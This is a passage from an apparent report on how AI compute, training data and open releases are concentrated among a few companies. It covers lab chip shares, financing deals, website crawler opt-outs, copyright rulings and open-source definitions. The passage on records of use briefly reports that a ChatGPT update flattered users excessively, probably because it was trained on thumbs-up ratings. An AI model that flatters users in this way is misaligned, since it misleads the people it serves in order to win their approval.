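The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. The share of the world's compute this represents depends on how many chips were running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but new chips take weeks or months to install. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running; if it takes six, about 12 million were.

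| Assumed delay between sale and use | World total | Five labs' share | OpenAI and Anthropic's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 million | 31% | 15% |
| Three months | 16 million | 38% | 18% |
| Six months | 12 million | 51% | 24% |

So the claim was probably false at the end of 2025. The 51% figure is likely too high, because a six-month delay would also leave DeepMind and Meta's lab with fewer working chips than are listed in the table of developers. With a three-month delay, the five labs exceed half only if nearly all are near the top of their ranges. Epoch AI also concludes that the five labs probably had less than half.

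The rest is used for many purposes, including recommending videos, generating images, running open-weight models, research in biology and robotics, and training at smaller AI companies. Challengers would struggle to draw on it, because a good part sits inside Google and Meta serving their advertising businesses, and the remainder is spread over many users. A new developer that wants 100,000 chips at once will most likely have to go to a hyperscaler or one of a few specialised cloud companies. The better-supported version of the claim is that a few companies own most of the compute, and a partly different few use the largest blocks of it to build models.

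### What it means to rent

OpenAI and Anthropic rent their machines, which makes them more like IBM's mainframe customers than like owners of personal computers. They have more suppliers to choose from than IBM's customers did, but several of those suppliers are also their investors or competitors.

Amazon both invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing capacity. In April 2026, Anthropic committed more than $100 billion over ten years for up to 5 gigawatts of Amazon's capacity, and Amazon agreed to invest $5 billion in Anthropic, with an option for up to $20 billion more, according to *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (Axios, 2026). Google supplies Anthropic with chips while selling Gemini, a rival to Claude. SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI, agreed in May to rent servers to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month until 2029, though either side can cancel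 with 90 days' notice, according to the Chinese financial news article *IPO前的军备竞赛！Anthropic11个月内锁定5170亿美元算力，但仍落后OpenAI* (龙, 2026).

A supplier with a competing model could in principle raise its prices, favour its own lab when chips run short, or decline to renew a contract. It could do so without bad faith, since it may need the chips for its own products. Running short is also expensive for the customer. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026) reports that this included $5 billion in short-term commitments at much higher prices than multi-year contracts.

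Dependence also runs the other way, because suppliers have staked a lot on these customers. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces how Anthropic obtained more than a gigawatt of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs with the chip company Broadcom, without paying for them up front:

1. Investors committed to lend $34.5 billion to a company set up for this one deal.
2. That company buys the equipment in stages and leases it to Anthropic for five years.
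3. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and repay the loans.
4. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the equipment sold, and must cover remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a limit.

The main guaranteed portion pays 5.75% interest. Investors also lent $4.5 billion without Broadcom's guarantee, at a higher rate of 8.5%, partly because they would be repaid last. By November 2026, Broadcom was backing a $63 billion chip deal, according to *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026).

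Epoch AI takes this as evidence that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the leading labs. That seems right for Anthropic, whose revenue was growing very fast, but a new developer with no chip supplier willing to share the risk would have to borrow on worse terms, if it could borrow at all. This kind of financing therefore probably widens the gap between the leaders and everyone behind them.

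### If the leaders keep growing faster

OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's total roughly tripled in 2025. Epoch AI uses these rates for a deliberately simple projection. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the total triples. Each year their share is multiplied by 4/3, so after *t* years it is:

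share = 20% × (4/3)ᵗ

It doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% in five. The same assumptions determine how many of the world's new chips the two companies would have to obtain.

| Years from start | Share of all AI compute | Share of the next year's new compute they would need |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 30% |
| 1 | 27% | 40% |
| 2 | 36% | 53% |
| 3 | 47% | 71% |
| 4 | 63% | 95% |
| 5 | 84% | 126% |

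In the fifth year the two labs would need nearly every new AI chip on Earth, and in the sixth, more than all of them. So the growth rates have to converge, probably well before then, because Google, Meta and SpaceX want chips too. The result is very sensitive to the assumptions. If the two labs grew 3.5-fold a year instead of fourfold, their share after five years would be 43%.

The leading companies' spending on compute is still growing quickly in 2026. Anthropic's went from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in a single quarter, and Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts its growth at about fourfold a year, against threefold for OpenAI. OpenAI committed to spending around $50 billion on compute in 2026. *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic told US regulators it expects to spend more than $895 billion in the coming years,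 mostly on infrastructure and about half of it before the end of 2030. But spending is an imperfect guide to capacity, because a company that pays more per chip gets less compute for its money.

Money may still run short. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (April 2026) put the hyperscalers' expected capital spending on AI for the year at nearly $700 billion. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, as of June their total capital spending was on course by the third quarter to exceed the cash their businesses brought in, which would leave them relying on savings or borrowing. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading labs use most of the world's compute, quadrupling it again would mean more than doubling capital spending every year, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion. That would be possible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

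The labs' own income also matters because they have to keep up the payments. Anthropic's revenue grew by 141% in the second quarter of 2026 and 45% in the third. At 45% a quarter, revenue would more than quadruple in a year, which would be plenty. But Blodget (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)*, estimated monthly revenue from these totals and found almost no growth between July and September. These are only estimates, and three months is a short time, but Anthropic has made very long commitments against revenue that customers can mostly withdraw.

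A slowdown might not spread control more widely. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that a collapse like those in the railway industry could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. Unlike most of their smaller competitors, the hyperscalers have other businesses to support them.

### The suppliers underneath

Further growth also depends on chips that only a few companies can make. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's designs account for over 60% of the world's AI compute, and Google's and Amazon's account for much of the rest. Google's position is strengthening quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s. That is more than the median estimate for OpenAI's entire fleet nine months earlier.

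Nvidia and Google design their chips but do not manufacture them. Taiwan's TSMC makes the logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, for both. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron dominate production of the fast memory that sits beside the dies. Advanced packaging then joins the memory to the dies. Packaging and memory, rather than logic dies, held back production in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. A lab that designs its own chip to escape Nvidia's prices therefore has to compete with Nvidia for the same scarce memory and packaging.

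The hobbyists of 1975 also depended on a few chip makers, but a single chip was enough for a working computer. Anyone with about $25,000 could buy an H100. A frontier training run, however, needs tens of thousands of them in one place, with fast connections between them and enough electricity. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts would power about 1.5 million average American homes. Land with a large grid connection and the necessary permits is scarce. Epoch AI found that Anthropic was using five separate sites, financed with about $15 billion of debt, partly to avoid waiting for one developer to build everything.

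AI compute is as unevenly divided among countries as among companies. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that, since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. Huawei's large data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Most of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese developers, so the labs that do the most to offset the concentration of AI are in a country with relatively few chips.

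### Universities

Universities once built many of the leading models. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI* reports that industry produced 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. Companies, alone or with universities, had the top model on 26% of twenty standard tests in 2013 and on 90% by 2022. In 2021, industry's models for one well-known image-recognition test were on average 29 times larger than academic ones.

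Talent and data also help explain the gap between industry and universities. Nearly 70% of new AI PhDs went to industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004, and technology companies have user data that universities cannot match. But there is also direct evidence that academics are short of chips. In Canada, academic demand for the processors used to train models rose 25-fold after 2013, and the national research computing platform could recently meet only about a fifth of it.

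These figures stop in 2022, and the gap in spending has since grown much larger. The same article mentions a plan for a US national research resource that would give academics computing and data, at $2.6 billion over six years, and calls that sum modest. The plan works out to $433 million a year, which Anthropic spent on compute in all of 2023 and about every four days in the third quarter of 2026.

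Even a moderately sized model is hard for an ordinary research group to build. A group with eight H100s would need almost twenty years to supply the chip time that went into Olmo 3. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 supplied the same amount roughly every 47 minutes.

Academics still do AI research, and in 2020 most papers at the field's main conferences had no author from industry. But the kind of work academics can do has changed. In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) found that purely academic teams had become less common in research that needs a lot of compute, especially on large general-purpose models, and that academics were increasingly working with open pretrained models from industry. A group that starts from someone else's weights can study only what the developer chose to release. Besiroglu and colleagues worried that these changes would leave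 universities less able to scrutinise the most influential systems.

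## Training data: public text, licensed collections and records of use

Most training text comes from the public web, where a small team can collect nearly the same text as a large company. Developers license other text from the publishers and websites that control it. They also train on records of their users' activity and on exercises they pay experts to write, and outsiders rarely see either.

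### How a web crawl becomes a training set

A crawler is a program that follows links from page to page and saves a copy of each. Common Crawl, an American non-profit, has run one since 2008 and gives away the results, now hundreds of billions of pages. Most of them are useless for training. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues processed them as follows:

1. They took 104 of Common Crawl's periodic snapshots, up to the end of 2024, and extracted the text from the page code. This gave them 252.6 billion documents.
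2. They filtered out spam, adult sites, very short or very long pages, pages full of symbols or repetition, and text in languages other than English. That left 38.8 billion.
3. They removed duplicates. Two thirds of the remaining documents were exact copies of others. After also removing near-copies and repeated passages such as page footers, they had 9.7 billion documents, or about 8 trillion tokens.
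4. They used small classifiers to sort the documents into 24 topics and 20 levels of quality.
5. They trained many tiny models, each on a different blend of topics, and fitted a formula that predicted test results from the blend. They used it to set the final proportions.

The final mix drew on about 3.2 billion web documents, roughly one in eighty of the team's initial collection. Web pages supply 76% of its tokens, academic PDFs 14% and computer code 7%.

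Raw web text is free apart from the cost of storing and processing it. Cleaning it takes skill, but many of the methods are public. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes a process that turned 96 Common Crawl snapshots into 15 trillion tokens, and reports that each stage of cleaning improved the models trained on the data. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a model trained on 20.7 trillion tokens. Its developers cleaned their web text with a freely available toolkit and added quality filters made by fine-tuning an open-weight model. A lead in cleaning web text is therefore probably hard to keep, although nobody outside the closed labs knows how good their private filters are.

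### Websites close to crawlers

Site owners can ask crawlers to stay away through robots.txt, a small file that names crawlers and the parts of the site each may visit, but compliance is voluntary. OpenAI's training crawler is called GPTBot, and Common Crawl's crawler is CCBot.

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) documented how quickly website owners began using robots.txt to restrict AI crawlers. The researchers, working as the Data Provenance Initiative, studied 14,000 web domains behind three training sets derived from Common Crawl. About 4,000 were the largest sources of text, and the rest were a random sample. The team recovered monthly copies of each site's robots.txt and terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024. They counted a site's text as restricted if its robots.txt completely blocked at least one of the main AI developers or web archives.

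The share of all tokens restricted by robots.txt rose from about 1% in mid-2023 to between 5% and 7% in April 2024. Among the largest sources, it rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year, with news sites adding restrictions fastest. Terms of service restricted far more, around half of the text, but most crawlers do not follow them. Longpre and colleagues forecast that robots.txt would restrict another 2 to 4 percentage points of the text by April 2025. This was about right, since *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) found that obeying the robots.txt files of January 2025 removed 8% of the tokens from a different web collection.

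Estimates of how many sites block AI crawlers in 2026 vary widely because they cover different sites. AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index (Nov 25, 2026)* (2026) examined the 10,000 most popular sites and first reported that 25.2% blocked GPTBot. Four days later it corrected this to 16.8%. It had counted 715 sites that refused requests for their robots.txt as blocking all crawlers, but under the standard, crawlers should treat an unavailable file as no restriction. Some of those sites probably keep crawlers out by other means, so the corrected figure may be a little low.

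Ordinary sites are much more open to AI training. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, checked 3.4 million sites in five European countries and found that the share opting out ranged from 0.7% in Germany to 3.8% in the Czech Republic. More than 70% of the Czech and Slovak opt-outs came from a platform's default setting. Lawenda took the lists of sites from Common Crawl, which misses sites that block its crawler. Lawenda estimated from a random sample of Slovak domains that such lists miss about a third of the opt-outs.

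Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, can also block crawlers outright. Rijo (2026) reported in *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* that 17% of Cloudflare's sites block AI training, while under 1% block search. Cloudflare said in *Your site, your rules* (2026) that, for newly signed-up sites, it would block training crawlers by default on pages with advertisements from 15 September.

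| Source | Date | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | April 2024 | Text from sites that shut out at least one AI organisation | 5–7% |
| Longpre and colleagues | April 2024 | The same, for the largest sources only | 20–33% |
| AnswerIndex | November 2026 | Popular sites with a readable robots.txt that block GPTBot | 16.8% |
| Rijo | September 2026 | Cloudflare sites that block AI training | 17% |
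| Lawenda | October 2026 | Listed sites in five countries that opt out | 0.7–3.8% |

These figures do not form a trend, but they all suggest that large and popular sites restrict crawlers first. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, found the same pattern within a single dataset, where 10.6% of the top million sites blocked GPTBot, compared with 25.2% of the top thousand.

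When websites block AI crawlers, they restrict the shared supply of text most. Of the 14 AI crawlers and agents that AnswerIndex checked, sites most often blocked CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, at 17.8%. A site owner who blocks CCBot to keep text from commercial labs also keeps that text from universities, which seldom have the means to crawl the web themselves. Large companies have their own crawlers and can negotiate access. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found news sites that blocked the popular AI crawlers except the one whose owner had a licence. Southern (2026) reported in *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers* that Reuters and Time now admit only crawlers they have approved.

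Search companies have a further advantage. Google, Apple and Microsoft each use one crawler for both search and training, and few sites can do without appearing on Google. Cloudflare argues that this unfairly favours established search companies, though it has a commercial interest because it sells tools for managing crawlers. In September 2026 Cloudflare introduced a setting, announced in *Have it both ways* (2026), that keeps a site in search results while asking these companies not to train on it. Microsoft aims to honour the request from early 2027. The crawlers still collect the pages, so site owners have to trust the companies not to train on them.

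Blocking a crawler today does not delete what it saved earlier. *US Publishers Demand Common Crawl Stop Scraping Their Content* (Southern, 2026) reports that Digital Content Next, an American publishers' association, demanded in June 2026 that Common Crawl stop collecting its members' work and remove protected material from its archive. If Common Crawl deleted those pages, companies that had already downloaded them could keep their copies, but newcomers would have no obvious source for them. This could give the companies with copies a long-lasting advantage over newcomers.

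So far, obeying opt-outs seems to have little effect on a model's performance. Fan and colleagues trained two models with 1.5 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each, one with the opted-out sites and one without. Across ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the model trained with those sites averaged 42.5 and the one trained without them averaged 42.8. Also removing 1,158 news publishers barely changed the average, to 42.6, probably because other sites republish much of the news. Performance did fall in medicine, where a few big publishers hold much of the good text. The models were very small, and a larger one might have learned more from the missing pages. The Swiss AI Initiative also obeyed opt-outs when training Apertus, removing text from sites that had blocked AI crawlers since the original crawl.

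### Licences, settlements and who can pay them

Buyers and sellers of text behind a paywall or a contract usually keep the price secret, but press reports give some idea. In February 2024 Reuters reported that Google's deal with the discussion site Reddit was worth about $60 million a year. The Wall Street Journal valued OpenAI's agreement with News Corp, the newspaper's owner, at more than $250 million over five years, and Amazon's with The New York Times at $20 million to $25 million a year. Individual books can cost less. In 2024 the publisher HarperCollins offered some authors $2,500 a title for three years' use by an AI company, and took the same amount for itself.

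Licensing deals need not be exclusive. Reddit signed one with OpenAI three months after its deal with Google became public. A lead in licensed text therefore tends to last only until a rival that can afford the same text licenses it.

Courts are still deciding when developers need a licence at all. In the United States, the answer depends on fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, 2026) reports that two California judges ruled for AI companies on fair use in June 2025, though one of them said that such copying will often be illegal. The judge in Anthropic's case allowed the company's scanning of millions of printed books it had bought, but not its downloading of millions from pirate libraries. Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 a book, and the settlement received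 final approval in July 2026.

The other important ruling concerns ROSS Intelligence, a start-up that built a legal search tool. ROSS asked for a licence to Westlaw, the leading legal database, but Westlaw's owner refused because ROSS was a competitor. ROSS trained its tool on material drawn from Westlaw's case summaries anyway. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that this was not fair use. The court distinguished the tool from generative AI, so its decision does not settle the cases against chatbot makers.

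Critics of strict copyright argue that it protects rich AI firms from competition, and the figures partly support this. Anthropic's settlement equals about two weeks of its spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, but more than 500 times the cost of the Olmo team's training run. If that team had paid even one cent for each web document in its mix, it would have paid about $32 million, over ten times the cost of the chips. Litigation alone can put a small company out of business. ROSS closed in 2021, blaming the cost of the lawsuit, more than five years before the appeals court ruled.

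Copyright also burdens developers most when they publish their data. Releasing a training set that contains a copyrighted book gives the public copies of the book and makes the evidence easy to find, whereas a closed lab keeps its copy private. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) note in *The Common Pile v0.1* that legal complaints have forced takedowns of the Pile, an earlier open collection.

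One objection to training on data without permission is that the people who made it deserve a say in its use. Kandpal and colleagues cite an estimate that paying the people who wrote a typical training set, even at low wages, would cost billions of dollars. Large and small developers alike currently avoid that expense. Longpre and colleagues warn that if owners have no good way to refuse AI training, they may put their work behind logins and paywalls, and then small developers would lose access too.

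How much copyright law favours rich companies depends on the rule a country adopts. A ban on pirated books need not favour them much, since half a million second-hand copies at, say, $10 each would cost $5 million before scanning. Obeying opt-outs costs even less, at least at current levels. If developers had to license every document, only a few companies could afford the payments or the staff to negotiate them. European Union law lets research organisations mine text to which they have lawful access, and owners can opt out only of mining by others. This helps universities but does little for start-ups.

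### What only operators and their suppliers have

Companies that run popular models see what people ask, which answers they rate highly, and where they give up or correct the model. Programming tools also record whether programmers keep suggested code. Outsiders can seldom buy these records, but they can buy or build expert-written tasks and practice environments for the later stages of training. The tasks are difficult and come with reference answers or marking schemes. The environments, built by software firms, include copies of online shops in which a model must complete an order and a program checks whether it succeeded. In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on such environments over the following year.

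There is good evidence that records of use help improve models. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned models mainly on requests from the company's customers, with answers and rankings from about 40 contractors. People preferred the output of the resulting model with 1.3 billion weights to that of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Cursor, which makes a code editor, reported in 2025 that training on users' reactions to its suggestions led to 21% fewer suggestions and a 28% higher acceptance rate. It was handling more than 400 million requests a day, a volume no newcomer could match.

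But OpenAI's experiment also shows that a small amount of data can be enough, since the worked examples covered only about 13,000 requests. Feedback can also make a model worse. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT that flattered users excessively, and later said that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. Anthropic had already built some of the strongest models of their day when it began, in 2025, to train on consumers' chats unless they opted out. This suggests that it thought the chats were worth having but could do without them.

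DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had only a small consumer business when it released its R1 model in January 2025, yet R1 matched OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and programming tests. OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models. If so, DeepSeek would have indirectly gained some of the benefit of OpenAI's data.

Researchers have also gathered conversations themselves. To build a dataset called WildChat, they offered the public free access to ChatGPT through their own site and recorded a million conversations with users' consent. Longpre and colleagues compared a sample of these with the largest web sources in one training set and found a large mismatch between what the web supplies and what people ask for. News sites supplied nearly 40% of the text, but fewer than 1% of requests concerned news, while over 30% asked for creative writing. WildChat's users were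 probably more technical than average, so the exact shares may not hold elsewhere.

Developers of popular models may also keep customers because of the experience those customers gain with the models. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) considers a company that builds an application on one developer's model and learns, through use, how to adapt it. If the company later switches to a rival model, it loses some of that experience. In the paper's mathematical model, if the experience is valuable enough, the first developer charges a low fee early on to encourage use and earns the money back once the company is reluctant to leave. Forcing the developer to be fully open can then backfire, because the developer gives up on keeping the company as a customer and raises its early fee.

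Their result weakens if the experience carries over to other models. The work is theoretical and does not measure how much experience carries over in practice. Xu and colleagues mention that Cursor combines models from several developers, which suggests that a skilled customer can avoid depending on a single developer.

The advantage from records of use looks strongest in products like Cursor's, where feedback arrives within seconds and clearly shows whether the model helped. It looks weaker for mathematics and much of programming, where a developer can generate problems and check answers without users. A lead in these areas depends more on paying for good tasks and environments, and on having the compute to train models on them.

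### Open datasets and how well they work

Anyone who accepts the legal risk can skip most of this work and download a finished training set. FineWeb covers English, and *FineWeb2* (2025) starts from the roughly 60% of Common Crawl's text that FineWeb excluded as non-English. Dolma 3, the collection behind Olmo 3, is also public, and *SwaFlow* (2026), a study of an experimental kind of language model, reused it almost unchanged. However, models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% of open-model downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence*.

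Ettinger and colleagues compared base models trained on published data with others whose developers released only the weights. Each score below is an average over a group of tests, out of 100.

| Base model | Training data | Mathematics | Programming | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | Published | 61.9 | 39.7 | 74.5 |
| K2-V2 70B | Published | 72.9 | 38.4 | 75.7 |
| Apertus 70B | Published, opt-outs removed | 39.7 | 23.3 | 70.0 |
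| Qwen 2.5 32B | Withheld | 64.7 | 48.3 | 82.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Withheld | 62.0 | 36.3 | 80.1 |

The best models trained on published data are competitive in mathematics but trail by several points on science questions. The difference should not be attributed entirely to the data, since Qwen 2.5's developers trained on up to 18 trillion tokens, about three times as many as the Olmo team. Apertus scores lowest, but Fan and colleagues' experiment gives little reason to blame the opt-outs. Apertus's developers also covered far more languages than the others, and these tests are mostly in English.

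FineWeb and Dolma each carry an open licence that covers the collection as a whole but not the individual documents, whose writers keep their rights. Kandpal and colleagues built the Common Pile to avoid this problem. It holds about 8 terabytes of text from 30 sources, all either out of copyright or under licences that let anyone use, change and share it. It includes research papers, court decisions, patents, old books, computer code and transcripts of more than a million YouTube videos. The team avoided sources whose licence labels they did not trust, because people often repost copyrighted work under a free licence they have no right to grant. For web pages, they searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for Creative Commons notices and then checked the thousand largest sites by hand.

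They first compared datasets by training identical models with 1.7 billion weights on 28 billion tokens from each. The Common Pile model beat those trained on three earlier openly licensed collections on every test. The model trained on FineWeb did better on most tests, but the Common Pile model came first on two tests of academic and scientific knowledge. The Common Pile model did markedly worse on everyday common sense, probably because its training data contains few personal blogs, hobby pages and tutorials.

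The team then trained Comma, a model with 7 billion weights, on 1 trillion tokens. It beat models of the same size and training length, including Meta's first LLaMA, on more than half the tests, and did especially well at programming. A version trained on 2 trillion tokens was competitive with Llama 2. Openly licensed text was therefore enough to train a model that matched small models from 2023, which many people had doubted.

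Neither version came close to current practice in 2025. Qwen3 8B, a model of similar size trained on 36 trillion tokens, beat Comma on most tests. Kandpal and colleagues stress that the comparison is unfair, because Qwen3's training was 18 to 36 times as long, but they could not simply have trained longer on the same data. They already had to repeat some sources up to 16 times to reach 2 trillion tokens, and a model learns less from each repetition. Reaching 36 trillion with the same mixture would take nearly 300 passes through the most repeated sources.

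## What an open release contains, compared with source code

Programmers read a program's source code to learn how the program works, edit it to change what the program does, and compile it to build a new copy. With a neural network, these tasks require separate files, and a developer can publish some of the files and withhold the rest.

### The parts of a release

A complete release has seven parts:

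- Weights, the learned numbers. For Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, they come as a 1.56-terabyte download, according to the newsletter Interconnected.
- Inference code, the program that loads the weights and uses them to turn a request into an answer.
- Training code, which covers the programs that filtered the data and set the weights, along with settings such as the step size.
- Training data, the text itself.
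- A data description, which explains where the text came from and how the developer chose and cleaned it.
- Intermediate checkpoints, copies of the weights saved during training. Researchers use them to find out when a model acquired an ability, and can restart training from any of them.
- Evaluation records, meaning test scores and the prompts and settings behind them.

Developers nearly always publish the first two, and differ over the rest.

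| Part | Muse Spark Open (Meta, October 2026) | Nemotron 3 Nano (Nvidia, December 2025) | Olmo 3 (Allen Institute for AI, November 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Inference code | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training code | Tools for further training only | Yes | Yes |
| Training data | None announced | A large part | Yes |
| Data description | None in the announcement | Yes | Yes |
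| Intermediate checkpoints | None announced | The base model, but no full series | Yes, from every stage |
| Evaluation records | Scores and methods, with a full report promised | Scores and the means to rerun the tests | Scores and the means to rerun the tests |

Muse Spark Open has 816 billion weights and uses 42 billion of them for each token. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) points users to the weights, public programs for running them and a report on its test methods. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) describes additional code for running the model faster and fine-tuning it. These materials help people use and change the finished model, but very little in them explains how Meta made it. In *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*, Riley (2026) could report little about the data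 except that training relied on what Meta calls "real developer workflows", such as long debugging sessions.

The published model, Muse Spark Open, also differs from the one Meta sells. Meta made it by giving its commercial Muse Spark 1.2 extra safety training, because the open version has to work without the safeguards built into Meta's own services.

Lambert uses Nemotron as his main example of a release between the two extremes, because Nvidia publishes much of the data but not all of it. Nvidia's stated policy is to release the data it has the right to redistribute. It probably loses little by doing so, because anyone who follows its recipe will need chips, and Nvidia sells most of them.

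Releases as full as Olmo 3 have mostly come from non-profits, universities and public programmes. BLOOM, a volunteer project from 2022, is still one of the largest, with 176 billion weights, two and a half times as many as the biggest Apertus model. Slater and Masiello (2023), in *Will Open Source AI Shift Power from ‘Big Tech’?*, reported that BLOOM's training ran for 117 days on a computing grant worth about €3 million. BLOOM was trained on only about 366 billion tokens, which by the usual rule took about 4 × 10²³ FLOP. Three years later, the Olmo team got more than twice as much computation for a similar sum.

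The research collective EleutherAI built Pythia in 2023 to study training itself. Its models differ in size but were trained on the same data in the same order, with 154 checkpoints for each. The Apertus project also respects website owners' opt-outs. At Marin, which began at Stanford, contributors post the plan for each experiment before they run it and leave the failures online. Those failures are valuable because labs use so much of their compute on experiments that never appear in a finished model.

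### Two definitions of open source

Whether a release with weights but no data counts as "open source" depends on the definition, and the Open Source Initiative maintains two. The older one, the Open Source Definition, covers software and has ten points, mostly about the licence. For example, the licence must allow free redistribution and modified versions, and may not exclude any person, group or field of use. The program must also include its source code.

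The Open Source AI Definition is separate from the older Open Source Definition, which covers software. The Open Source Initiative published version 1.0 of the AI definition in October 2024 after a two-year process, and its executive director, Stefano Maffulli, called it a starting point (BigDATAwire, 2024). It was needed because the older definition requires source code in the form a programmer would prefer to modify, and nobody had settled what that form is for a trained network. People still confuse the two definitions. When Mozilla checked releases against the AI definition's data requirement, it listed the software definition's ten points beside the results, though none of those points mentions training data.

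Under the AI definition, anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The Open Source Initiative says these freedoms depend on having three things:

- Data information, detailed enough that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". It must describe all the training data, including any that the developer cannot share, and how the developer obtained, selected, labelled and filtered it. It must also list all publicly available data, and all data obtainable from third parties, including for a fee, and say where to get it.
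- Code, meaning the complete source code for processing the data and for training and running the system, under a licence that the organisation has approved.
- Parameters, meaning the weights and other settings, under approved terms. Intermediate checkpoints are an example of what this might include.

The same requirements apply to anyone who calls only a model or its weights open source. A model such as GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, can therefore have a fully open-source licence without meeting the definition.

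The definition requires information about the data, but not always the data itself. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* goes further and sorts data into four classes. Developers must share "open" data, which anyone may copy and pass on. They must say where to get public web pages and data that others can buy or request. For data that they cannot share, such as medical records, a detailed description is enough. A hospital could use that description to assemble a dataset with the same structure from its own patients' records. A developer who reads only the definition might conclude that a list of links is enough for open data too.

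Volunteers tested existing models against the definition. Pythia, the first OLMo and Google's T5 were among those that passed. BLOOM would probably have passed with a different licence. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because of missing parts, restrictive terms or both. The organisation does not certify models, so these results are only illustrative.

### Must the data be public?

The Free Software Foundation, which Stallman founded in 1985, holds that a machine-learning application is free only if all its training data and the related scripts are free too, according to FOSS Force (2025). In slides for FOSDEM, a developers' conference in Brussels, the foundation's staff explained that users should be able to retrain a model from scratch as well as train it further. The foundation would still call a medical diagnostic model trained on private records nonfree, but thinks that using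 it could be "ethically excusable", FOSS Force reported.

A commenter in the forum thread *FSF announced basics of free ML Application definition* raised a more practical objection. For many models, most of the work seems to be collecting and curating data, and outsiders can't improve a dataset they can't see, so they are excluded from most of the project. In free software, by contrast, anyone can send corrections to the main part of the project.

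When a developer describes a dataset but keeps it private, outsiders cannot directly confirm that the description is accurate or complete. The standard of a "substantially equivalent system" does not help much, because testing it would mean paying for a training run.

The Open Source Initiative replies that training data is not source code. People write a program line by line, but a network acquires its abilities during training, which even its makers find hard to repeat exactly. Developers who want to change a model usually start from the weights rather than the original data. The organisation adds that the law often lets a developer train on data but not share it, so requiring publication would limit open source AI to a small niche of models trained only on open data, while proprietary developers would train on everything.

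The Comma models, trained only on openly licensed text, fell well short of a similar-sized model from 2025, so the organisation is right that a strict rule would severely limit open models. Its medical example is less persuasive as a defence of withholding the training data of general language models, because that data is mostly web pages, books and code. Olmo 3 shows that a developer can publish such data if it is willing to accept the legal risk, though a large company would be a more attractive target for lawsuits.

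Free-software developers disagree about whether a model can count as free without its original training data. In April 2025 Mo Zhou, a developer of Debian, a volunteer-run version of Linux, proposed that the project treat models without that data as failing its guidelines. Eight others seconded the proposal, but Debian's *General Resolution* (2025) records that it was later withdrawn. Stefano Zacchiroli took a middle position, calling non-open data "less nasty" than non-free code. A reply in *Non-LLM example where we do not in practice use original training data* (2025) noted that many other free-software projects apply their rules only to code and have long accepted restricted data, such as the artwork in games. Debian is unusual in applying its rules to everything it distributes.

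### What the licences allow

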